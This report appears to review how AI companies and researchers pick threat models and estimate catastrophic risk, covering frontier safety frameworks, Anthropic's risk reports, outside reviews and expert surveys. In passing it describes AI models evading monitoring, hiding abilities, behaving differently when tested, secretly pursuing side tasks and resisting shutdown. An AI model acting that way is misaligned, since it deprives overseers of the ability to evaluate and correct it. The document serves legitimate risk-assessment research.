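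The difference is clearest for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks this ability directly, while Meta treats it as one possible cause of a bad outcome, in which new abilities appear faster than the company can test them. Meta's approach makes it easier to see why the ability matters, but OpenAI's would still cover it if it proved dangerous in a way no scenario described.

Meta departs from its usual method when it deals with loss of control. It defines the outcomes as two failures of control, in which people can no longer evaluate a model's safety before release or can no longer monitor it in use. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, but it doesn't try to list the possible disasters because many "may not be reasonably foreseeable". This seems sensible, but it also shows that starting from outcomes works best when people can already picture them.

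Meta publishes 12 scenarios covering eight outcomes and says some other possibilities need more research. One is that people gradually lose the skill to supervise AI because they have relied on it for so long. Meta has also held off on including nuclear weapons, because the main obstacle to building them is getting the materials, not the information.

The "net new" criterion can conflict with the tests that follow it. Meta includes an outcome if nobody could achieve it without general-purpose AI. But it defines an uplift study, an experiment on how much AI helps people with a task, as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A new model could look harmless in such a study because an older one already gave most of the help, even though Meta included the outcome because AI makes it possible.

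Meta has changed its standards as well as its list. Under its first framework, Meta rated a model "high" or "critical" only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The 2026 version mainly uses "substantially contribute", which should cover more models. Meta also relaxed its response to a critical rating from "stop" to "develop with mitigations".

### How persuasion moved between frameworks

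OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside CBRN weapons, hacking and autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It now addresses persuasion risks through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts disagreed about the revised framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

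The five criteria probably explain much of this decision. A false story about a candidate spreads over days or weeks, during which journalists can correct it, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable. Propaganda is also much older than AI, so OpenAI would have to show that AI had made something new possible. A critic could reply that elections are hard to rerun, and that a false story published the night before a vote leaves no time for a correction. With persuasion outside the framework, investigators can still ban an account that is already spreading propaganda, but no level of persuasive ability now triggers extra safeguards before release.

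Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) gives the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". This excludes most everyday persuasion, such as an advertisement or a chatbot that talks someone into a different holiday.

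Google has also tried to measure manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) published a method in March in which researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model tries to steer them. Afterwards, the researchers measure changes in attitude and behaviour. Google still called its manipulation threshold "exploratory" in March. The April version of its Frontier Safety Framework keeps manipulation as a misuse risk alongside CBRN weapons and hacking, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary.

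Meta has no separate outcome for manipulation, but one of its cybersecurity scenarios covers scams in which AI chooses the victims, invents a persona, wins their trust over a long period and moves the money. Because the harm must be large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, a romance scam run on tens of thousands of fake accounts could qualify, but a campaign that used the same accounts to change votes would not. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for persuasion, and the company leaves risks outside the policy to its usage rules and its research on social effects.

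The companies could agree on how far a chatbot can shift opinions and still arrive at these four treatments. They could disagree about whether a slow, partly reversible harm belongs in a framework for catastrophes, and a trial with more participants would not resolve that.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess large-scale manipulation even if their own frameworks leave it out. OpenAI explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, so a reader who looked only at its Preparedness Framework might wrongly conclude that the company had no duty to assess persuasion.

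### Anthropic's argument that its threat models are sufficient

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues explicitly that it has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, which developers rarely do. The report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. This argument appears in the part on misalignment, which rests on eight numbered claims.

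In the first six claims, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely. It adds that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if it were wrong. The seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", and the eighth is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

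Anthropic needs the seventh claim because the report assesses specific pathways one by one, and low estimates for those are weak evidence about any it missed. The report spends about two pages on this claim and about twelve on the claim that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Length is a poor measure of quality, but the seventh claim is also unusually hard to test. Researchers can train a misaligned model to see whether their methods detect it, but they have no comparable way to find pathways they failed to imagine.

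The four headings in the report's section on limitations cover hidden abilities, sudden changes as models grow, models' awareness of being tested, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. These are all ways a model might be more dangerous than its test results indicate. None concerns a pathway that the report might have missed. Anthropic also had its own AI model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment. This might catch errors of logic, but Claude is closely related to the systems under assessment and may well overlook the same things its makers do.

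Even if the seventh claim is right, it supports only the pathways within misalignment, not the choice of the report's three subjects. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that the core threat models leave out cyberattacks. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone is not catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice. The omission is striking because OpenAI was considering that same month whether one of its models had critical hacking ability. Anthropic's threshold of "existential threats" is much higher than OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so both companies may be applying their own rules correctly.

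### Why Anthropic changed its weapons threshold

In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, with the stated reason "to better track the threat model of concern". Its March 2025 policy had set the equivalent threshold at the ability to substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to design, test, produce and spread a new weapon capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19, but would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if it had only the best AI models of 2023.

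This is much closer to a full risk scenario than the 2025 wording because it names an actor, an obstacle and a magnitude. The fixed date also helps by stopping the baseline from rising with each new model. It is hard to judge whether the threshold is stricter or looser overall. A private team is less formidable than a state, so a model that helps only such a team can now meet the threshold. But replacing a world-leading specialist is harder than giving substantial help, and a model that only made existing specialists twice as fast might not meet it.

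Deciding whether a model can replace such a person requires other experts to judge its work. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not do this, and noted that the assessment depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. The most recent automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026. Anthropic had met a similar difficulty with its earlier threshold for automated research, writing in February that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

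### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In its review of the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR thought this could also contribute to the danger. The reviewers also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

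AI would meet Anthropic's current threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could plausibly account for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. A doubled rate means two years of progress in one, so if the normal improvement is ninefold a year, it would become 81-fold. Anthropic revised the definition twice between April and July 2026 and admits that it has been hard to put into practice.

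METR returned to the subject after the August report, this time with access to a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it read the company's early warning threshold differently, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

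The misalignment section, which includes the claim about sufficient threat modelling, received a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can test its reasoning and propose their own pathways, but they are less able to discover that the company saw something worrying and left it out.

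Access has since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Earlier, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models above the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

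### Whether the available tests cover the risks

Choosing an outcome to evaluate is of limited use if no test for it exists. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's Code lists as sources of risk. Most of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

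This is good evidence that a company could not assess loss of control with popular public benchmarks alone, but much weaker evidence about what companies test in private. Meta, for example, checks whether a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can secretly pursue a second task while doing the first. Counting questions also measures coverage only roughly, because one task that takes an AI agent a day may reveal more about autonomy than a thousand multiple-choice questions.

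Listing misuse scenarios comes at an earlier stage, and Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not do it systematically. A company without such a list can't tell which tests it lacks. Meta's framework is better than most because its scenarios and criteria are public, but outsiders can't see which candidate scenarios the workshops rejected or which criterion each one failed. Murray and colleagues' cyber study at least described the categories it started from.

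A reporting standard called STREAM could make the link between scenarios and tests easier to follow. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It initially covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Developers who follow it disclose:

- what ability each test measures, which threat it relates to and what score would cause concern
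- how they built and graded the test
- which version of the model they tested, and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities
- the results, with a measure of their uncertainty
- how people or other comparison groups performed
- how they reached their conclusion from the results, including what evidence would have changed it.

The first item would help readers most in judging which outcomes a developer chose to evaluate. If a developer lists five biological scenarios and its tests relate to only three, readers can see the gap. But STREAM covers only tests that a developer has run, so a developer could follow it fully without mentioning a scenario it had overlooked.

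### What companies leave out of their documents

Frameworks and risk reports don't necessarily include every outcome a company considered. When an outcome is missing, the company may never have thought of it, may have examined and rejected it, or may be testing for it privately. Readers usually can't tell which explanation is correct, even though they differ greatly in whether, and how badly, the company has failed.

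Developers deliberately withhold some information. Meta leaves out the detailed steps in its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness with security. Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

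METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

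## Surveys and elicitation studies of expert estimates

Meta's framework has no procedure for combining conflicting expert opinions, but other fields use expert elicitation, a set of structured methods for asking specialists for numerical estimates and combining their answers. AI researchers have started to use these methods because there are few past cases from which to calculate the risks. In one recent study, nine people answered a great many questions about a single type of cyberattack, and in another, 272 people answered questions about 24 risks. The experts disagreed widely in both studies, though much of the disagreement doesn't show in the published averages.

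### The IDEA protocol

The nine people were the cybersecurity experts who supplied estimates for the ransomware model in Murray and colleagues' cyber study. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues explain that they followed the IDEA protocol, which has four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the background material, such as incident reports and past attack rates, and makes a first set of estimates alone.
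2. **Discuss.** The experts meet to compare their estimates and question each other's reasons.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second and final set of estimates, again alone.
4. **Aggregate.** The researchers combine the final estimates.

Everyone commits to a number before the meeting, so nobody can simply copy the most senior person's estimate. In the meeting, people can then discover that they have understood a question differently. In the cyber study, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, ran the discussion and probed the experts' reasoning. The team also gave the experts simple calibration exercises, since many specialists have little practice in estimating probabilities.

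For each item, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence in the range.

An expert estimating the chance that an extortionist with AI gets into a small company's network might give a low estimate of 20%, a high estimate of 50% and a best estimate of 35%, with 80% confidence that the range contains the true value. If the expert is well calibrated, about eight in ten ranges given with that confidence will contain the true value. A colleague who gave the same three estimates with only 50% confidence would be much less certain. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce the overconfidence that appears when researchers ask everyone for, say, a 90% range.

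### Nine experts on one type of ransomware

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record or had joined similar studies, and nine agreed. The workload may help explain why so few did. The ransomware model required 50 estimates, each with four numbers, over two rounds, so one expert could have to supply 400 numbers, plus reasons. The team reduced this a little by skipping any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, but a single model could still take up to a month of part-time work.

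The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread in the quantity estimates grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the spread in the probability estimates stayed about the same. The variation probably reflects real uncertainty in part, since nobody had yet seen what criminals would do with an AI system that could solve the hardest test tasks.

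But Murray and colleagues caution that the difference may arise only because quantities have no upper bound, while probabilities cannot exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds half the time, AI can at most double its chance of success, but an expert could still estimate that AI will multiply the number of attackers by 50. The ceiling can also make experts' estimates look closer than they are. Two experts who put an attacker's chance of success at 80% and 95% seem to agree, yet the first expects defenders to stop four times as many attacks as the second does.

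The team then checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it used a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, to relate the width of each range to the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's mean. A score of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as the expert moved further from the group, and a score of 0 would mean there was no such pattern. The nine scores ran from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, which is a strong tendency to give wider ranges when further from the group. The mean was 0.38.

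A low score isn't necessarily a fault. An expert who has spent years negotiating with ransomware gangs may have good reason to be confident in an unusual answer about ransom payments. Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could be far from the truth. The measure also ignores the answer to the fourth question, so an expert who gives a narrow range but only 50% confidence in it would look more certain than they are.

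Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert had ignored the baseline, which would be easy to do when filling in dozens of boxes. The expert might also have thought that the baseline was wrong, or that AI would hinder the attackers. The cause matters because the model multiplies its factors, so this answer cuts the expert's estimate of total harm to a third of what it would otherwise be. Another expert gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of AI ability, which could reflect carelessness or a considered view that something other than AI limits that part of the attack.

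When the team combined the nine experts' answers, the mean estimate of total harm with AI was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a small number of very high outcomes pulled it up. The mean alone is therefore a poor guide to what a typical expert believed.

### A panel of 272

Saeri and colleagues published a much broader Delphi study in June 2026. In a Delphi study, participants never meet, but they answer in rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Between rounds they could look at the group's comments, an AI-written summary of those comments, and charts of the group's ratings. The survey form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may have encouraged people to leave them unchanged.

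In a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For the main question, the group asked how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over the next five years. The experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

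The panel estimated the chance of catastrophe from 24 risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments take cost-effective measures, and the average estimate was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One participant noticed that people seemed to lower their estimates by round numbers such as five or ten points, and wondered how much of the change was just habit.

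MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The full paper is more cautious and describes the averages as summaries of expert beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The 10% line is only a reference point, and a small change in the definitions could move some risks across it.

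The 18 figures also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. If all 18 described the same event, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

### The spread behind an average

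The study reports a 95% confidence interval for each average. The panel's mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with an interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the mean might move if the researchers repeated the study with a similar group of people, not the range in which most experts' answers fell.

Experts can disagree widely even when the confidence interval for their mean estimate is narrow. Suppose that 84 of 120 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 36 put it at 60%. The mean is 21.5%, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 17.0% to 26.0%. This is almost exactly the published result, yet none of these experts gave an answer inside the interval. Seventy per cent of them gave a figure below the 10% line, although the mean is more than twice as high as that line. With four times as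 many experts split in the same way, the interval would be half as wide, but the disagreement would be just as large.

The published intervals can still give a rough idea of the real spread. A confidence interval for a mean is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, n. Rearranging this gives:

standard deviation ≈ √n × (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.92

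The table applies the formula to the five risks the panel rated most severe, with n set to the number of experts who said they knew about each risk.

| Risk | Experts | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the mean | Approximate standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
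| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

These figures are approximate. If a fifth of the experts had skipped the question, the standard deviations would be about a tenth smaller. But in every row the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since probabilities can't be below zero, the answers must be lopsided, probably with many low figures and a few very high ones. This fits Saeri and colleagues' finding that most experts' overall severity scores were close to "substantial", the middle level, but that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe.

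In the written comments, one expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing catastrophic harm, while the panel's mean was about 14%. On discrimination by AI systems, one expert put 70 points on "substantial" harm, 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic". Another thought that even with sensible safeguards, the world would struggle to keep losses from discrimination below $20 billion a year. These comments illustrate the disagreement but don't show how common each view was, because the researchers selected them from a larger pool.

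### One severity scale, several readings

The $20 billion figure is not a threshold on the study's scale, which describes five levels of harm in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. For financial loss, "substantial" means $1 million to $100 million, "severe" means $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Several commenters nevertheless refer to $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, apparently after dividing $100 billion by the study's five years.

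Adding up the harm from many incidents is a reasonable way to read a question about harm "over the next 5 years", but it leads to much higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe. One expert wrote that AI scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". For someone who takes that view, catastrophe is close to certain. An expert who imagines a single disaster would probably give a much lower figure. In another comment on the same risk, an expert gave only a 5% chance of "severe" harm and described a fraudster tricking an employee who has access to a hospital or power grid. Two experts could therefore agree on how much money scammers steal and still give very different estimates.

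Saeri and colleagues tested the scale on six experts before the survey. They then raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so the scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion, which a risk costing $10 billion a year would reach in five years. One participant asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

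The same participant called the question "severely flawed" for a different reason. If a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's pay, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another expert raised a similar problem about formulas that estimate kidney function. Some overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who may then miss out on transplants. The expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond the number expected under the most likely alternative, perhaps a blood test that the same patients couldn't afford. Each expert had to choose a baseline alone.

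The summary score is also hard to interpret. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the study numbers the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, using the experts' probabilities as weights. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm therefore scores 3. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm also scores 3, although its expected financial cost is at least 500 times as high. The score is useful for separating minor risks from major ones but for little else. The top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little.

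### Overlapping categories

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which assigned each documented risk to the single category that fitted it best. The experts had to start from a category and think of the harms it might include, and different experts thought of different harms for the same category.

The category "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a weapon, while "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system that pursues the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories. The two highest estimates of the chance of catastrophe in the study, 21.5% and 21.0%, may therefore refer partly to the same events. One expert justified a high rating for dangerous capabilities by citing deaths from AI-assisted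 drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but these deaths fit at least as well under "Weapons and cyberattacks".

Other experts also placed harms in unexpected categories. The definition of "false information" is limited to AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, but one expert based a rating on the cost of deliberate scams, which have their own category. One expert counted a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot under "competitive dynamics", on the grounds that competition leads companies to build chatbots that please their users. Another put suicides linked to chatbots under "loss of human agency". An assessor looking for the panel's view of the lonely teenager scenario would have to check at least three categories, including "overreliance and unsafe use", and could not get a number for it from any of them.

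Some risk categories cause others. The expert who put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% explained that weak regulation leads to unsafe AI systems, which then cause the damage. By that reasoning, nearly every AI disaster could count as a governance failure. Someone who counted only the direct effects of bad regulation would give a much lower figure without being any more optimistic about AI.

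An assessor using the study to choose which scenarios to write should probably treat its categories as areas to search, not as separate dangers with known probabilities.

### Disagreements that survived three rounds

Saeri and colleagues set a formal test of agreement for two parts of the survey, in which experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it. At least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The share of ratings exactly on the median also had to exceed a threshold, which is 60% in the main text but 50% in the supplement.

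The experts often agreed about extreme cases but rarely about moderate ones. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% passed the test for agreement, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This may partly be due to arithmetic, since the median can fall in the middle when half a panel thinks a group is highly vulnerable and the other half thinks it is hardly vulnerable. A moderate median can therefore mean either that experts hold a moderate view or that they are deeply divided.

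The study has no such test for severity because the researchers thought, reasonably, that a standard cut-off would not suit answers that spread probabilities over five levels. A mean of at least 10% for 18 risks therefore does not show that the experts reached a consensus on them.

Some participants changed their minds after reading the comments. One raised a rating for regulators to "highly responsible" after deciding that companies would not fix biased systems without them. Others became firmer in their views after reading similar arguments. One kept regulators at "minimally responsible" throughout, and compared the majority's view to saying that judges are responsible for crimes. Another round of charts was unlikely to settle this disagreement, because the expert objected to the question rather than to anyone's evidence.

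A meeting might have helped more with the severity scale. If the people who divided $100 billion by five had discussed the question with those who were picturing a single disaster, someone would probably have noticed the different readings quickly, and the researchers could have clarified the question before the next round. But a single meeting was hardly practical with 272 people in 37 countries, and anonymous rounds let people disagree with prominent experts without having to do so in public. One possible compromise is to run a small IDEA-style discussion first, to find out how people read the questions, and then send the improved version to a large panel.

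### Who counts as an expert

Few people know both how advanced AI works and how harm occurs in a particular field. Murray and colleagues name this shortage as a limitation of their cybersecurity study, even though cybersecurity is closer to AI than most fields. A similar study of biological weapons would need people who understand both language models and laboratory work with viruses.

Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. These criteria are sensible for identifying experts on AI risk, but they don't require expertise in the field of harm. The experts also chose for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew about. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes malware, autonomous weapons and pathogens, so a malware specialist who chose that category also rated the chance of an engineered pandemic.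 The 84 people who rated it may have included virologists, but their ratings can't be separated from the published average.

Recruitment can also bias the estimates. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey, about the same proportion as in the cyber study. The rest of the panel came through other channels, including a public self-nomination form. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

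As a partial check on the second problem, experts of every specialism chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but only 20th in the severity ratings, so specialists in overreliance did not exaggerate its importance relative to the wider panel, at least on the severity scale. The wider panel may have cared about something that scale doesn't capture well, such as harm that is modest for each person but affects a great many people. No risk was in the top three for more than 27% of the experts.

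The panel was not fully independent of the research its results might seem to confirm. Many of the study's contributing authors also served as experts on the panel. The contributing authors include Murray, Mylius, Jackson, Raman and Ziosi, who wrote or co-wrote several of the main papers on AI risk assessment. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but if the same danger appears in both the survey and one of those papers, an assessor should be cautious about counting them as two separate pieces of evidence.

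Another option is to ask people who are good at forecasting, whatever their subject. Saeri and colleagues decided against this because they thought generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that this may have made their numbers less accurate, since earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments, including one that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, produced estimates from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the gap between these and the Delphi panel's figures must come from the definitions, because the tournament's threshold was around 800 million deaths and the panel's was 1 million deaths or $100 billion. The comparison therefore can't show which group was closer to the truth. Nobody has a record of forecasting events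 that have never happened, and a good record on elections or prices may not carry over to them.

Researchers can also divide a question so that each group answers the part it knows best. Suppose that AI specialists think there is a 40% chance that, within a year, an AI system will be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Virologists put the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 2% if such a system exists and 0.5% if it does not. The overall chance is then:

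0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 1.1%

If tests later show that a system already has the ability, the researchers can replace the 40% with 100%, and the estimate rises to 2% without another survey of virologists. This is a considerable advantage when AI is improving quickly. The Delphi panel's estimates combine both judgements in one number, so they are hard to update for AI systems released since November 2025. Murray and colleagues' methods paper describes work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that keeps these judgements separate for biological risk. Righetti and Halstead start from a specific assumption, such as AI raising the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. They then estimate how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic.

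The cyber study divided the question in a similar way. Its experts did not have to predict when an AI system would be able to solve a given test task, but they still had to judge what else such a system could probably do. If a system solved a hacking puzzle, a security analyst who rarely uses AI might conclude only that it can solve that puzzle, while an AI researcher might infer that it could run most of an attack by itself. Dividing the question therefore reduces the need for experts who know both fields but does not remove it.

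## Experiments on anticipating and measuring misuse

Surveys record what experts believe about AI risks, and experiments can test some of those beliefs by changing one condition and comparing the results. Researchers have used experiments to study whether people think of more harms when they have help, whether language models can replace a panel of experts, and how much AI improves people's performance at tasks that misuse would require.

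### Tools that suggest harms

The early experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they used language models long out of date. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that combines each group of people an AI system might affect with each kind of mistake it might make. For a hiring system, one combination is an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects. The tool turns each combination into a short story that breaks off at "you may be harmed because". For five AI systems, 98 online workers and the language model GPT-3 completed the stories. Only 7% of their 4,113 answers were nonsense or not really harms.

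The workers' answers and GPT-3's answers covered about the same number of harms, but often different ones. For a loan system, the workers' answers covered an average of 9.0 types of harm per affected group, GPT-3's covered 10.3, and the two sets combined covered 13.7. This gain may not come from combining people and AI, because the combined set had six answers to each story and the separate sets had only three each. Six answers from workers alone might have produced a similar gain.

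The design also excluded most misuse. In pilot tests, when a story did not specify how people would use the system, the workers and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses instead of harmful consequences, so Buçinca and colleagues added the use to the story. That was sensible for a loan system, but for a general-purpose chatbot the problematic uses might have been the most valuable answers. A tool that starts from mistakes would also miss the fraudster, because the fraudster's account notices contain no mistakes.

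Farsight, a tool from the same period, suggests both intended uses and misuses to people writing instructions for a language model. Its developers tested it on 42 employees of a large technology company. Each participant listed the harms an email summariser might cause, practised on a different system with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide, and then, without help, listed the harms an article summariser might cause. Those who had used either version of Farsight listed two or three more harms than before, while those who had used the guide did not improve. Raters judged the later harms about as likely and as severe as the earlier ones. However, the raters agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance, so they could easily have missed a real change in quality.

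Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, point out that such tools were for individuals, although companies usually assess risks in teams. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, half of them with an AI assistant. Six workshops discussed a companion chatbot and four discussed a system for allocating donor kidneys. They report that teams with AI produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot and 22% more about the kidney system, though the second figure is about 41% when calculated from the counts in the paper's results.

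These ideas included benefits and safeguards as well as risks, and the gain for risks alone was much smaller. Teams with AI listed 96 risks for the chatbot and 46 for the kidney system, compared with 80 and 42 for teams without it. Raters judged the chatbot risks from the AI-assisted teams to be somewhat more plausible and severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, plausibility and severity hardly differed. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, not transplant medicine, so they may not have recognised good medical ideas.

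The people who used AI to discuss the chatbot also felt less anxious about it and more comfortable recommending it to a friend. This is slightly worrying in a tool for finding risks. The safeguards they had listed may have reassured them, but nobody had built or tested those safeguards.

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a September 2026 trial in which a tool brainstormed risks before the discussion began. A language model played people with a stake in a companion chatbot, such as designers and regulators. Each simulated person suggested others whom the system might affect, and the tool linked them into a network through which they exchanged ideas. The tool prioritized risks raised by those who connected otherwise separate groups.

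The researchers then divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams. Some teams started from the simulated group's list of risks and the others from a list by 45 AI practitioners. Teams with the simulated group's list came up with more risks overall, particularly risks to society and risks that arise from how people relate to chatbots. This is fairly good evidence that the starting list matters. But every team had a list, so the trial can't show whether either list was better than none, and 11 teams is few for comparing categories of risk.

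### Comparing professionals with the public

Another way to find more harms is to ask different people. In a scenario-writing study, participants write a short story about how a technology might affect their lives or work, and researchers classify the harms it describes. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) used this method to study generative AI in the news, with stories of about 300 words set five years ahead.

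*Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) applies this approach to legal disputes. In spring 2025, 50 legal professionals and 50 other citizens, with half of each group from the EU and half from the United States, each spent at least 25 minutes writing a story. The researchers checked the stories for AI-written text and asked suspected participants to withdraw if they had used AI. This removed 19 stories, which the researchers replaced.

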